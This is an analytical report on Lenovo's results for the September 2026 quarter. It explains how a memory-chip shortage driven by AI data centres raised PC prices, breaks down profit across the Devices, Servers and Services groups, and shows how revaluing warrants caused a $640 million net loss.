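Lenovo shipped 22.4% fewer PCs in the September quarter than a year earlier, 张 reported, yet the Devices group's revenue rose 15%. Lenovo charged much more for each PC, mainly because a worldwide shortage of memory chips had made PCs more expensive to build. Expensive models also made up a larger share of the PCs it sold, and its tablet and phone revenue grew. The group's operating margin was 7.1%, the same as in the June quarter.

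### From AI data centres to PC prices

A PC needs DRAM chips to hold the programs and files in use, and NAND flash chips to keep data when the power is off. AI servers need far more of both kinds of memory, and the same few manufacturers supply the PC and server markets. These manufacturers cannot quickly make more when data centre orders jump, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC estimate cited in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). PC makers have to compete for the rest.

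Memory and storage prices rose by at least 60% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Omdia cited in Rallies' *TechTarget’s Omdia Forecasts 12% PC Shipments Drop on 60% Memory Cost Surge*. The memory and storage for a mainstream PC then cost $90 to $165 more than a year earlier. IDC reported in December that memory prices were still rising.

PC makers raised their own prices in response. By July 2026, comparable PCs cost around 20% to 40% more than a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global PC market hit by rising costs and delayed demand* (2026). Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's flagship Surface PCs went up by $500.

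Expensive memory affects cheap PCs most. An extra $130 in parts costs, near the middle of Omdia's range, is 26% of the price of a $500 laptop but only 6.5% of the price of a $2,000 one. Omdia expected shipments of PCs under $500 to fall 28% in 2026, while shipments of high-end models might still grow a little.

### Why shipments dropped so suddenly

Shipment figures count the PCs that makers send out, many of them to retailers and distributors, rather than the PCs that people buy. Early in 2026, makers and sellers stocked up before prices rose, and many consumers and businesses bought early. Worldwide shipments therefore fell only 3.8% in the June quarter, even though prices were already climbing.

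PC shipments then fell 20.1% in the September quarter, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Sellers still had plenty of stock from earlier months, and high prices were putting buyers off. Shipments were also 9.1% lower than in the June quarter, although the third quarter is normally larger than the second. IDC also blamed short supply and disrupted deliveries.

The year-earlier quarter had also been unusually strong. Microsoft was about to end free support for Windows 10, and many businesses were replacing PCs that could not run Windows 11. ICTbusiness' *PC Shipments Accelerate in 3Q25* put Lenovo's shipments at 19.4 million, up 17.3% from a year earlier, which implies about 16.5 million in the September quarter of 2024. IDC counted 14.9 million in the latest quarter, only about 10% fewer than two years earlier.

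### How much more each PC had to earn

Lenovo shipped 22.4% fewer PCs, so it needed an average price about 29% higher to keep PC revenue level (100 divided by 77.6 is 1.29). The average price had to rise about 42% for PC revenue to grow 10%.

Lenovo described the increase in its average price only as "double-digit", which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. A 10% increase would have left PC revenue about 15% lower than a year earlier. The group's 15% growth doesn't show how PC revenue changed, because it includes other products.

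Besides the 65% rise in tablet revenue, 凤凰网 reported double-digit percentage growth in revenue from Motorola phones. The group also sells monitors, accessories, software and some services. If PCs made up three quarters of the group's $15.1 billion of revenue a year earlier, PC revenue was about $11.3 billion and revenue from everything else was about $3.8 billion. The other products would have had to grow about 60% to account for the group's whole $2.3 billion increase. Tablets grew that fast, but phones probably did not, since Lenovo would have had good reason to publish a growth figure that high.

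If the other products grew 30% instead, they added about $1.1 billion. That leaves about $1.2 billion of growth for PCs, or roughly 10%. The estimate depends on the assumed share of PCs, but sales to businesses also suggest that PC revenue rose. Commercial PC revenue increased by nearly 20%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Lenovo Turns a Loss in Fiscal Second Quarter* (2026). If those sales made up 60% of PC revenue, total growth of 10% would mean consumer PC revenue fell by about 5%.

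Lenovo's tablet business grew in a shrinking market. IDC expected worldwide tablet shipments to fall 8.6% in 2026, a smaller drop than for PCs because memory makes up less of a tablet's cost. Phones followed much the same pattern as PCs, with Motorola relying on higher prices and more expensive models. Lenovo said premium phones such as the folding Razr brought in a record 37% of phone revenue in the June quarter.

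### Higher prices and more premium PCs

Lenovo's average PC price rose both because individual models cost more and because buyers chose more expensive models. Premium PCs made up 63% of its PC shipments in the September quarter, up from 49.5% a year earlier.

Nearly all of the decline in Lenovo's shipments came from cheaper PCs. Applying those shares to IDC's shipment figures gives about 9.6 million premium PCs in the 2025 quarter and 9.4 million in the latest one. Shipments of other PCs fell from about 9.7 million to 5.5 million, or by more than 40%.

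Some of that was probably Lenovo's choice. IDC had predicted that makers would favour midrange and premium PCs to offset the cost of parts, according to PC Gamer's *PC shipments grew in 2025*. A maker short of memory usually earns more by putting it in a $1,500 laptop than in a $500 one.

The effect on the average price depends on how much more a premium PC costs. If it sold for twice as much as an ordinary one in both years, the change in mix alone would raise the average by about 9%, the figure used in the table. The increase would be about 5% at one and a half times the price and about 14% at three times.

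| Rise in Lenovo's average PC price | Change in PC revenue | Price rise for similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | down 15% | 1% |
| 20% | down 7% | 10% |
| 29% | no change | 18% |
| 42% | up 10% | 30% |
| 48% | up 15% | 36% |

If Lenovo's price increases were similar to the 20% to 40% that Omdia gives for comparable PCs, its average price rose by between 31% and 53%, and its PC revenue grew by between 1% and 18%. The 10% growth estimated above is near the middle of that range. At 10% growth, about three quarters of the rise in the average price came from charging more for similar PCs, and about a quarter from selling more premium ones.

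The true effect of the mix may be smaller. If Lenovo defines premium PCs by price, an unchanged laptop that rose from $950 to $1,150 would cross a $1,000 threshold, and Lenovo would count the price increase as a shift toward premium PCs.

### Why the margin held up

To keep the same percentage margin, a PC maker has to raise its price by more than its costs rise. A laptop that sells for $700 and earns $50 of operating profit has a margin of 7.1%. If memory adds $130 to its cost and the maker raises the price to $830, the profit is still $50, but the margin drops to 6%. The maker would have to charge about $840 to restore the 7.1% margin, and would then earn about $60 on each laptop.

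The Devices group nearly did this. Its margin was probably a little higher a year earlier, although Fryba described it as unchanged. In that earlier quarter, the Server and Services groups together supplied about 33% of the three groups' operating profit, which implies a Devices margin of about 7.3%. Because the 33% figure is rounded, the margin could have been anywhere from 7.1% to 7.4%.

Bloomberg reported that memory costs were squeezing Lenovo's margins, as Dina noted. In August, AsiaOne's *China's Lenovo posts 43 per cent jump in Q1 revenue* (2026) had described the company as benefiting from the memory shortage. Both accounts are partly true of the devices business, whose margin may have slipped slightly but whose operating profit rose by roughly a tenth even though it shipped far fewer PCs.

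Counterpoint Research said Lenovo's buying power and long relationships with suppliers protected it from the worst of the parts shortage in the June quarter, according to EMSNow's *Memory Crunch Ends PC Recovery as Global Shipments Decline*.

### A smaller share but a wider lead

Lenovo put its share of the PC market at 23.8% in the September quarter. That was down from the record 25.6% it reported a year earlier, although Fryba wrote that the company had expanded its share.

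The 1.8-point drop between those two figures overstates Lenovo's loss of share, because IDC has since revised the older data. IDC's *PC Shipments Accelerate in Q3 Signaling Steady Refresh of Existing Installed Base* (2025) counted 75.8 million PCs worldwide in the September quarter of 2025. IDC now puts that total at 78.5 million, but it barely changed the figures for Lenovo, HP or Dell. Lenovo's share of the larger total was 24.6%, so its share fell 0.8 points over the year. The table shows the revised figures, from 凤凰网's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026).

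| Maker | Shipments, Sept quarter 2025 | Shipments, Sept quarter 2026 | Change | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 19.3m | 14.9m | down 22.6% | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| HP | 15.0m | 10.3m | down 30.9% | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Dell | 10.1m | 7.6m | down 25.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Apple | 6.7m | 5.9m | down 11.3% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Asus | 6.0m | 5.5m | down 8.6% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
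| Others | 21.7m | 18.5m | down 14.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| All makers | 78.5m | 62.7m | down 20.1% | 100% | 100% |

Lenovo's PC shipments fell faster than the market's in the September quarter, when the market shrank 20.1% by IDC's count and 21.2% by Omdia's. Until December 2025, they had outpaced the market for ten quarters in a row, according to Lenovo. They did so again in the June quarter of 2026, falling only 2.1%, according to Digital Citizen's *Global PC shipments fall 4.9 percent as memory shortages push prices higher*. In August, Lenovo said it was confident that it would continue to outperform the market and protect its margins. It largely protected the Devices margin in the September quarter.

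Lenovo's lead over HP widened from 5.5 percentage points of market share to 7.3 on IDC's revised figures, though Lenovo gives the latest gap as 7.2. The lead grew because HP lost 2.6 points, more than three times Lenovo's loss. In PCs shipped, the lead grew only from 4.3 million to 4.6 million. HP had already suffered a larger fall than Lenovo in the June quarter. Counterpoint said this was because HP sells heavily to consumers and to businesses buying midrange PCs, the customers most sensitive to higher prices.

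Apple, Asus and the smaller makers gained share in the September quarter. Combined shipments from Lenovo, HP and Dell fell 26%, while those from makers outside the top five fell 14%. The smaller makers' gains were unexpected, because in July IDC analysts Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) wrote that top brands such as Apple, Dell and Lenovo were using their scale to secure memory during the shortage and squeeze out smaller competitors. Changes in sellers' inventories may have distorted the figures for a single quarter.

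As with servers, shipment share doesn't account for price. Lenovo's lost shipments were nearly all cheaper models, so its share of shipments could have fallen while its share of PC spending rose.

The 23.8% share is also preliminary. If IDC later raises its market total for the latest quarter by 3.6%, as it did for 2025, without adding any Lenovo PCs, the company's share will fall to about 23%. Research firms also count the market differently. For the June quarter of 2026, Counterpoint gave Lenovo 25.6% and IDC first gave it 24.4%, although both counted 16.6 million Lenovo PCs.

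### IDC's forecast for PCs and phones

IDC expects the market to keep shrinking through 2027. The table combines its December forecasts as reported by Gangwar and by 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026).

| | PCs | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments in 2026 | 255m, down 13.9% | 1.09bn, down 14.0% |
| Average price in 2026 | up about 20% in the first nine months | $586, up 28.7% |
| Shipments in 2027 | 227m, down 11.2% | 953m, down 12.6% |
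| Average price in 2027 | up 15.7% | $682, up 16.5% |

In the first nine months of 2026, the whole PC market grew in the same way as Lenovo's PC business. Shipments fell 7% and the average price rose about 20%, so spending on PCs rose about 12%.

The last quarter of the year looks worse. For shipments to fall 13.9% over the full year after a 7% decline in the first nine months, they would have to drop by about a third in October to December. Even if the average price rises 34.8% in that quarter, as IDC expects, total spending on PCs would be about 10% lower than a year earlier.

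Lenovo could still do better than the market by selling more premium PCs and tablets. But revenue growth in its Devices group had already slowed from 27% in the June quarter to 15% in the September quarter. Sellers with too much stock may also offer discounts over Christmas, but IDC expects prices to stay well above their 2025 level.

For 2027, the forecast implies that PC spending will grow by about 3%. IDC expects phone revenue to grow 1.9%, but most of the lost shipments will be Android phones, the kind Motorola sells. IDC forecasts that sales of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Motorola's premium models may therefore become more important to its revenue.

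IDC has pushed back the date when it expects relief from the shortage. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected prices to ease somewhat from 2028, though not to return to 2025 levels. By December, IDC expected supply to improve only in the second half of 2028, with new capacity going first to AI and servers. Fryba reported that Lenovo expects growth in its server and services businesses to cushion weaker PC demand.

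## The services business and the split of profit between the groups

The Services group is the smallest of Lenovo's three groups by revenue but earns the most operating profit per dollar of sales. In the September quarter it brought in $3.1 billion, about a tenth of the groups' combined revenue, and made an operating profit of $801 million, about a quarter of their combined total.

### Support, managed services and projects

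The group's most basic product is support for Lenovo's own hardware. A laptop comes with a standard warranty, and the buyer can pay extra for longer cover, faster repairs or a technician who comes to the office. Companies buy similar contracts for servers and storage.

Under managed services, Lenovo might set up a company's laptops, answer its employees' calls for help and replace ageing machines for a regular fee. In a project, Lenovo designs and installs a particular system, such as the computing for a new factory.

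凤凰网 reported that managed services and projects together made up 63% of the group's revenue in the September quarter. That is about $1.9 billion, which leaves about $1.1 billion for support.

Support depends most directly on hardware sales, so the 22% drop in PC shipments will eventually affect it. The effect should be gradual because contracts last for years. If every contract ran for three years and Lenovo sold 20% fewer in one year, revenue from all current contracts would fall by about 7% the next year. Server sales, however, are increasing demand for support, since a new AI data centre needs installation and maintenance.

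### Equipment by subscription

TruScale is Lenovo's brand for equipment that customers pay for by subscription. Suppose a company needs 500 laptops that cost $1,200 each. It could spend $600,000 at once, or pay Lenovo $45 a month per laptop for three years, with support and replacements included. The subscription would cost $810,000 in total, spread over monthly payments of $22,500. TruScale also covers servers and storage, for which the fee can vary with use.

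TruScale is growing quickly, though Lenovo has published only growth rates for it. Yang Yuanqing told analysts in August that TruScale had grown 35% in the June quarter, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that its revenue at least doubled in the September quarter. Lenovo had also reported that TruScale bookings for servers and storage grew very fast in the June quarter. Bookings are signed contracts that bring in revenue later, so they may explain part of the acceleration.

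### Why services earn 26% when hardware earns 7% to 10%

For every $100 of revenue, the Services group made $26 of operating profit in the September quarter, compared with $9.60 for servers and $7.10 for devices. Most of the price of a PC or server goes to the companies that make its parts. Support contracts require technicians, call centres and spare parts, but many customers never make a claim.

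Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $100 for three years of support. If 150 laptops need a $300 repair, the repairs cost $45,000. Call centres and administration might cost another $25,000, which leaves $30,000 of the $100,000 as profit. Selling the contracts also costs little, because the salesperson is already talking to the customer about the laptops.

Customers often pay for support in advance. Lenovo records the money as deferred revenue, a liability, and moves it into revenue as it provides the service over the life of the contract. Alpha Spread's *Lenovo Group Ltd*, a summary of the August 2025 earnings call, put the deferred revenue from support at $3.5 billion. Lenovo's total deferred revenue was $4.2 billion at the end of June 2026, and about half of it was for services due more than a year later. These contracts make the services group's revenue steadier than hardware sales. Ken Wong,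 who heads the group, said the June quarter was its 21st in a row with revenue growth of at least 10%.

The group's margin was also 3.7 percentage points higher in the September quarter than a year earlier, when it earned about $570 million on revenue of $2.56 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue since then has added about 44 cents of operating profit. That is surprisingly high for a group that gets most of its revenue from managed services and projects, which usually need more staff than support contracts. Lenovo may be spreading its existing staff and systems over more customers, or choosing more profitable work. It does not publish separate margins for the three kinds of service.

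### AI services are still small

Lenovo's two main AI services brands are AI Factory, for customers building AI data centres, and AI Library, a catalogue of ready-made systems. Yang credited AI Library with 50% growth in project revenue in the June quarter.

Wong gave analysts two examples. Lenovo automated part of the IT support at a financial institution with more than 100,000 employees, which he said cut operating costs by more than 20%. It also installed inspection robots at 30 sites for an Asian energy company to reduce maintenance costs and equipment downtime. Wong did not name either customer or explain how the savings were measured.

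Lenovo has given no dollar figure for AI services revenue. Even if AI made up a fifth of the Services group's revenue, twice the share in the earlier example, that would be about $620 million a quarter, or 2% of Lenovo's total. Futurum's *Lenovo Q1 FY 2027* argues that services let Lenovo earn money from AI more profitably after it has sold the hardware. Services in general are more profitable than hardware, but Lenovo has not published a margin for AI services, and custom AI projects could easily be less profitable than warranties.

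### How the groups' profits compare

凤凰网财经's *巨亏6.4亿美元的科技巨头，股价却突然暴涨超7%* (2026) gives the operating profit of all three groups for the September quarter. The year-earlier profits in the table are calculated from revenue and margins.

| Group | Share of revenue, Sept quarter 2026 | Operating profit, Sept quarter 2026 | Share of profit, Sept quarter 2026 | Operating profit, Sept quarter 2025 | Share of profit, Sept quarter 2025 |
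|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 55% | $1,226m | 39% | about $1,100m | 67% |
| Servers | 36% | $1,091m | 35% | loss of about $33m | -2% |
| Services | 10% | $801m | 26% | about $570m | 35% |
| Total | 100% | $3,118m | 100% | about $1,640m | 100% |

Servers and services together made 61% of the groups' combined profit, up from 33%. Servers supplied about three quarters of the $1.5 billion increase in the groups' combined profit. Services profit rose by about 40%, but its share of the total fell from 35% to 26% because server profit grew much faster.

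Yang told reporters that Lenovo now had two engines for revenue and two for profit, 李 reported. Devices and servers bring in most of the revenue, while servers and services have the higher margins. Devices still made more profit than either servers or services.

### When servers could overtake devices

Winston Cheng, the finance chief, said the Server group could earn more than the Devices group as early as the next quarter, October to December 2026, if its growth continued. In the September quarter, it earned $135 million less. If the Devices group's profit stays the same and the Server group keeps its 9.6% margin, the Server group would need revenue of about $12.8 billion to match it. That is 13% more than in the September quarter, when server revenue rose by about a third from the quarter before.

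Even a lower server margin of 8.5% might be enough if the Server group's revenue rose 28% to about $14.4 billion. Supply may be the bigger obstacle, since Yang said a shortage of parts, especially memory, was limiting how many servers Lenovo could deliver.

Cheng also said that server revenue could pass devices revenue as early as the next quarter, 刘 reported. This looks much harder, because if devices revenue stayed at $17.4 billion, server revenue would have to rise 54% in three months. If server revenue again grew by a third, to about $15 billion, devices revenue would have to fall about 14% for servers to overtake it. IDC forecasts a steep drop in PC shipments, so some decline is possible, but higher prices and Christmas sales would offset part of it.

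### From the groups' profits to the company's profit

The groups' profits leave out some of Lenovo's costs and include some profit that the company has not earned from outside customers. Lenovo therefore adjusts their total to get the profit of the whole business, which it measures as adjusted operating profit. This measure excludes revaluations of warrants and investments, acquisition costs, and write-offs.

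Lenovo's June-quarter filing contains the figures for each step. The $218 million of finance costs is partly an inference. Lenovo lists none of the quarter's interest and similar costs as unallocated, so the groups must have paid them. Adjusted operating profit is measured before such costs, so they have to be added back.

| Step | April to June 2026 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined operating profit of the three groups | $2,684m | $1,366m |
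| Profit on internal sales | -$602m | -$393m |
| Head office costs | -$712m | -$414m |
| Depreciation and amortisation not charged to the groups | -$94m | -$94m |
| Finance costs charged to the groups, added back | +$218m | +$153m |
| Acquisition costs and write-offs, added back | +$40m | +$19m |
| Other small items | -$11m | -$5m |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1,523m | $631m |

The 2025 column is off by $1 million because of rounding. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of long-lasting assets, such as buildings and software, over the years Lenovo uses them.

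In the June quarter of 2026, 57% of the groups' combined profit remained as adjusted operating profit after deductions for internal sales and head office costs, up from 46% a year earlier. Both deductions grew, but together they grew more slowly than the groups' profit.

### Why internal sales matter for the split

When the Services group rents out a laptop from the Devices group, Lenovo must remove the internal sale from both revenue and profit. If the laptop cost $930 to build and the internal price was $1,000, Lenovo removes the $70 difference and earns its profit as the customer pays.

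Internal sales like this cannot explain a deduction of $602 million. The deduction equaled 39% of the $1,556 million of internal sales in the June quarter, while the Devices and Server groups had operating margins of only 7% to 9%.

Support contracts are a more likely source. Lenovo lists services among the products that the Devices group sells besides PCs. If a customer buys a laptop with a support contract, both groups may count the profit on the contract, the Devices group because it made the sale and the Services group because it does the work. Lenovo would then have to subtract the duplicate from the company's total.

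The filing does not divide the deduction between the groups, so their true shares of profit could be quite different from the published ones. The next table shows how the June quarter's split would change if the whole $602 million came from a single group.

| Share of profit, April to June 2026 | As reported | All deducted from services | All deducted from devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 45% | 58% | 29% |
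| Servers | 29% | 37% | 37% |
| Services | 26% | 5% | 33% |

Servers and services together could therefore have made between 42% and 71% of the profit, compared with the reported 55%. Some of the deduction may also belong to the Server group, which sells support contracts with its machines. The 61% for the September quarter has the same weakness. It fairly describes the profits Lenovo credits to each group, but it is a poor guide to how much profit the company would lose if it stopped selling PCs, because many of the support contracts would end too.

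### Head office costs and the September quarter

Head office costs rose 72% over the year to the June quarter, much faster than revenue. They include staff, legal work, and research that Lenovo does not charge to any one group. Lenovo attributed the increase to currency losses, money set aside for legal and other claims, and higher pay costs, including share-based and other long-term awards.

Currency losses, which rose from $6 million to $126 million across the company, explain a large part of the rise in head office costs. If all of them fell on the head office, its other costs rose about 43%, the same rate as revenue, and so had not yet begun to fall relative to sales.

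Lenovo's groups made a combined profit of $3,118 million in the September quarter, but the company as a whole had an operating loss of $117 million. Before a $1,906 million charge on warrants, it had an operating profit of about $1,789 million. The remaining difference of $1,329 million covers internal sales, head office costs and all the smaller items.

Adjusted operating profit was probably a little higher than $1,789 million, because Lenovo's adjusted measures also exclude items other than warrants. Excluding them added about $95 million to adjusted net income. If the effect on operating profit was similar or smaller, adjusted operating profit was between $1.8 billion and $1.9 billion, or about 6% of revenue, compared with 5.7% in the June quarter.

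## Why record sales ended in a $640 million loss

The $1,906 million warrant charge left Lenovo with its first operating loss since 2017, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cited. Finance costs and tax widened the loss from $117 million to $640 million.

Fryba blamed the loss on special items, including write-downs. The warrants account for about 95% of the $2.0 billion gap between the net loss and adjusted net income, so write-downs and other items explain little of it.

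### The Alat bond and the warrants

In May 2024 Lenovo agreed to sell a $2 billion convertible bond to Alat, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The bond pays no interest, and when it matures after three years Alat can take either its money back or Lenovo shares at a fixed price. Lenovo also agreed to open a regional headquarters in Riyadh, and Alat agreed to provide the premises for a factory.

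Lenovo proposed the warrants on the same day. Its circular to shareholders, *Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Issuance of Warrants Under Specific Mandate* (2024), sets out the terms. Each of the 1.15 billion warrants cost HK$1.43 and lets its holder buy one new share for HK$12.31 until January 2028, when the bond falls due. Shareholders approved both issues in September 2024 (Lenovo, 2024), and Lenovo completed them on 8 January 2025. The warrants raised about $212 million, which Lenovo planned to spend on expansion in the Middle East and Africa. If holders exercise all of them, they will pay Lenovo another $1.8 billion.

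Lenovo priced the warrants with the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method for valuing the right to buy a share. It used a share price of HK$9.47, the average for the previous 30 trading days, although the shares had closed at HK$12.04 the day before the board approved the outline terms. With the higher price, the formula gives about HK$3 per warrant, roughly double what buyers paid. The shares had fallen back to HK$9.68 by August 2024, so the average was closer to the market price when shareholders voted.

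The exercise price has dropped since then. Warrant holders receive no dividends, and after certain payouts and other changes to the shares, the terms lower the price and raise the number of shares per warrant in proportion. Bulletin Express' *Lenovo Group Limited (00992) Announces Monthly Return for November 2025* (2025) gave a price of HK$11.92 and a total of 1.1876 billion shares. The price has been HK$11.51 since 8 August 2026, which makes the total 1.23 billion shares by the same formula (1.15 billion × 12.31 ÷ 11.51).

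### Who bought the warrants

Alat bought the bond, but Lenovo does not name it as a buyer of warrants. Lenovo's *Completion Announcement* (2025) divides the 1.15 billion warrants as follows:

| Buyer | Warrants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| At least six outside investors, not named | 655.2m | 57% |
| Yang Yuanqing, chairman and chief executive | 273.2m | 24% |
| Wisdom Summit, a company through which senior managers invested | 221.6m | 19% |

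RYT9's *Lenovo เผยรายได้ Q2 โต 48%* (2026) described the warrants and convertible bonds as part of Lenovo's partnership with Alat. They belonged to the same package of transactions, but that does not make Alat a warrant holder. 凤凰网财经 named Sureinvest Holdings, a company wholly owned by Yang, a management vehicle, and other professional investors as warrant holders, which fits Lenovo's announcement. The announcement did not identify the outside investors, so it does not completely rule out an Alat holding among them.

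Yang paid about $50 million for his warrants. He had also agreed to take up to 330 million more warrants if too few managers wanted them, and to find investors for the rest.

Warrant holders who want to sell or exercise their warrants must first offer them to Legend Holdings, which counts Lenovo as a subsidiary. Holders who exercise their warrants and keep the shares must vote with Legend on matters that need shareholders' approval. These terms help Legend keep its influence, since new shares would shrink its stake, which was 31% in August 2024.

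Together, holders can sell or exercise only about 307 million warrants each year, but the limit does not apply to a final offer to Legend shortly before the warrants expire. Lenovo's August 2026 filing classed 53% of the warrant liability as current, which matches two years' allowances. Unless holders had already used part of the limit, the other 47% could remain outstanding until the last days before expiry. The warrants can therefore keep affecting Lenovo's results until early 2028.

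### Why a higher share price creates a loss

Suppose a company has sold someone the right to buy a share for HK$11.51. If its shares trade at HK$10, the holder won't use it. If they rise to HK$20, the company may have to hand over a share worth HK$20 for HK$11.51. Its obligation has grown to at least HK$8.49, even though its sales of PCs and servers haven't fallen.

Under HKFRS, a promise to issue shares can count as equity, the owners' part of the balance sheet, if it exchanges a fixed amount of money for a fixed number of shares. The company then does not revalue it. Lenovo's warrants do not qualify because Lenovo can choose to pay cash instead of issuing shares. The holder would pay the exercise price and receive the average market price of the shares over the following 20 trading days. This choice makes the warrants a liability unless every way of settling them would count as equity,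 and a cash payment would not.

Lenovo must therefore estimate the warrants' fair value, roughly what an investor would pay for them, at the end of every quarter. It records an increase as a loss and a decrease as a gain. Good news about the business can increase the reported loss, because a higher share price makes the warrants more valuable. AsiaOne reported that Lenovo's shares surged after its strong August results. According to 凤凰网财经, they reached their highest close of the year, HK$37.58, on 18 September, less than two weeks before the quarter ended.

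The table shows the liability since the warrants were issued. The figures for September 2025 and September 2026 are calculated from the reported gains and losses, and the September 2026 figure assumes that nobody exercised any warrants during the quarter. Conversions in the rest of this section use HK$7.8 to the US dollar.

| Date | Value of all the warrants | Value of one warrant | Gain or loss since the previous row |
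|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2025, price paid | $212m | HK$1.43 | – |
| 31 March 2025 | $330m | HK$2.24 | – |
| 30 September 2025 | about $325m | HK$2.20 | gain of about $4m |
| 31 March 2026 | $97m | HK$0.66 | gain of about $226m |
| 30 June 2026 | $1,787m | HK$12.12 | loss of $1,690m |
| 30 September 2026 | about $3,693m | HK$25.05 | loss of $1,906m |

In March 2026 the warrants were worth less than half what their buyers had paid. Six months later they were worth about 38 times as much as in March, and Lenovo had recorded $3.6 billion in losses on them.

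### What the later fall in the shares could do

Lenovo's shares had dropped to HK$16.35 by 20 November. If exercised immediately, the warrants are worth the share price minus HK$11.51, multiplied by 1.23 billion shares.

| Share price | Profit per share | Value on 1.23bn shares | Value on the original 1.15bn shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$37.58 (18 September) | HK$26.07 | $4.1bn | $3.8bn |
| HK$16.35 (20 November) | HK$4.84 | $0.76bn | $0.71bn |

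The liability should be somewhat higher than this simple value, because the shares could still rise before January 2028. If that possibility adds up to $300 million, the warrants would be worth about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion at a share price of HK$16.35. The liability was about $3.7 billion at the end of September, so Lenovo will record a gain of roughly $2.6 billion to $2.9 billion if the share price is still near HK$16.35 on 31 December.

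If Lenovo also repeated its September-quarter adjusted net income, its net profit under HKFRS would be around $4 billion, more than twice what it earned in the whole year to March 2026. Most of that profit would come from the fall in its share price. The gain would reverse much of the $3.6 billion loss from the previous two quarters, and the liability would fall to zero if the shares were below the exercise price when the warrants expired.

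Each HK$1 change in the share price changes the warrants' value by up to $158 million, which makes the net result hard to forecast. An analyst who assumed a share price about HK$4 too low could have missed the net result by around $600 million, which is the gap between the analysts' forecast and the actual loss.

### Why the convertible bonds are different

In June 2026, Lenovo sold another $2 billion convertible bond, due in 2033. Its holders can exchange it for shares at HK$35.74 each, though at first only if certain events occur. Because they would exchange a fixed amount of debt for a fixed number of shares, the conversion right counts as equity.

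Lenovo received $1,979 million for the bond after costs. It recorded $1,485 million of this as debt, which is what a similar bond without the conversion right would be worth, and the other $494 million as equity, which it does not revalue. The recorded debt has to grow to $2,000 million by 2033. Lenovo records that growth as notional interest, at about 4.3% a year, although it pays the bondholders no cash interest.

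Lenovo's revalued liabilities do not include Alat's conversion right either. Alat can convert its bond into 1.67 billion shares at HK$9.37 each. At a share price of HK$16.35, those shares would be worth about $1.5 billion more than the $2 billion Lenovo would otherwise repay. This difference is nearly twice the warrants' value at the same share price, but Lenovo records a loss only on the warrants when its shares rise.

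### From the operating loss to the net loss

Lenovo's pre-tax loss of $393 million was $276 million larger than its operating loss. In the June quarter the equivalent difference was $199 million, mainly interest and the cost of selling customers' unpaid bills for cash. The table compares the two quarters using figures from the August filing and 凤凰网财经.

| Step | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
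|---|---|---|
| Operating profit before the warrant loss | $1,709m | $1,789m |
| Warrant loss | -$1,690m | -$1,906m |
| Operating result | $19m | -$117m |
| Finance costs and other items, net | -$199m | -$276m |
| Result before tax | -$180m | -$393m |
| Tax | -$298m | -$320m |
| Result for the period | -$478m | -$713m |
| Share belonging to outside owners of subsidiaries | -$131m | +$73m |
| Net result for Lenovo's shareholders | -$609m | -$640m |

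凤凰网财经 pointed out that Lenovo had a tax charge despite its pre-tax loss, that the charge was 181% higher than a year earlier, and that the company had not explained why. The August filing suggests a likely reason. The warrant loss in its profit calculation is the same before and after tax, so it did not reduce Lenovo's tax bill in the June quarter. The September quarter's warrant loss presumably didn't reduce the bill either.

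Without the warrant loss, Lenovo would have had a pre-tax profit of about $1,513 million in the September quarter. The $320 million tax charge is 21% of that amount, an ordinary rate for a multinational and close to the June quarter's 20% on the same basis. Lenovo's subsidiaries also pay tax where they earn their profits, mostly outside Hong Kong, so a loss on the parent company's warrants would not cancel the tax on a profitable server business elsewhere.

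The last adjustment is for the outside owners of subsidiaries that Lenovo only partly owns. Their share of the June quarter's results was a profit of $131 million, which Lenovo had to deduct. In the September quarter their share was a loss of $73 million, which reduced the loss left for Lenovo's own shareholders. Changes in investment values may explain the reversal. About $118 million of the June quarter's after-tax investment gains belonged to these outside owners, and falling values could have had the opposite effect in the September quarter.

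### What adjusted net income leaves out

Lenovo removes seven kinds of item and any tax effects to calculate adjusted net income. The August filing gives the amounts for the June quarter. A positive amount means removing the item raised profit.

| Item removed | Effect on net income, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changes in the value of warrants | +$1,690m |
| Changes in the value of investments | -$95m |
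| Notional interest on convertible bonds | +$30m |
| Write-offs of intangible assets, property and unfinished construction | +$22m |
| Write-downs of stakes in associated companies | +$21m |
| Amortisation of intangible assets from acquisitions | +$14m |
| Other acquisition costs | +$1m |

These adjustments turned the June quarter's $609 million loss into adjusted net income of $1,075 million. In the September quarter, removing the warrant loss added $1,906 million and the other items added about $95 million, turning the $640 million loss into adjusted net income of $1,361 million.

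Lenovo still counts several costs in its adjusted results that it might have excluded. In the June quarter, these included $104 million of long-term staff awards and $126 million of currency losses. But in the December quarter of 2025, Lenovo also excluded one-time gains and charges, a general category missing from the August list, so comparisons between quarters need to allow for the difference.

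### The case for leaving out the warrants

Lenovo argues that the excluded items do not reflect its continuing operations and that removing them makes periods easier to compare. The argument is strong for the warrants, because their value depends on the share price on one day, and by late November the shares had fallen by more than half from their September high. EconoTimes' *Lenovo Revenue Rises 48% to $30.24 Billion in Fiscal Second Quarter* (2026) reported that, despite the loss, the board declared an interim dividend of HK$0.09 a share, which will cost about $143 million.

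Lenovo also excludes warrant gains, which can make its adjusted profit lower than its reported profit. In the June quarter of 2025, a $152 million gain helped lift net profit to $505 million, while adjusted net income was $389 million. Lenovo's adjusted result would also exclude the $2.6 billion or more that it might gain in December.

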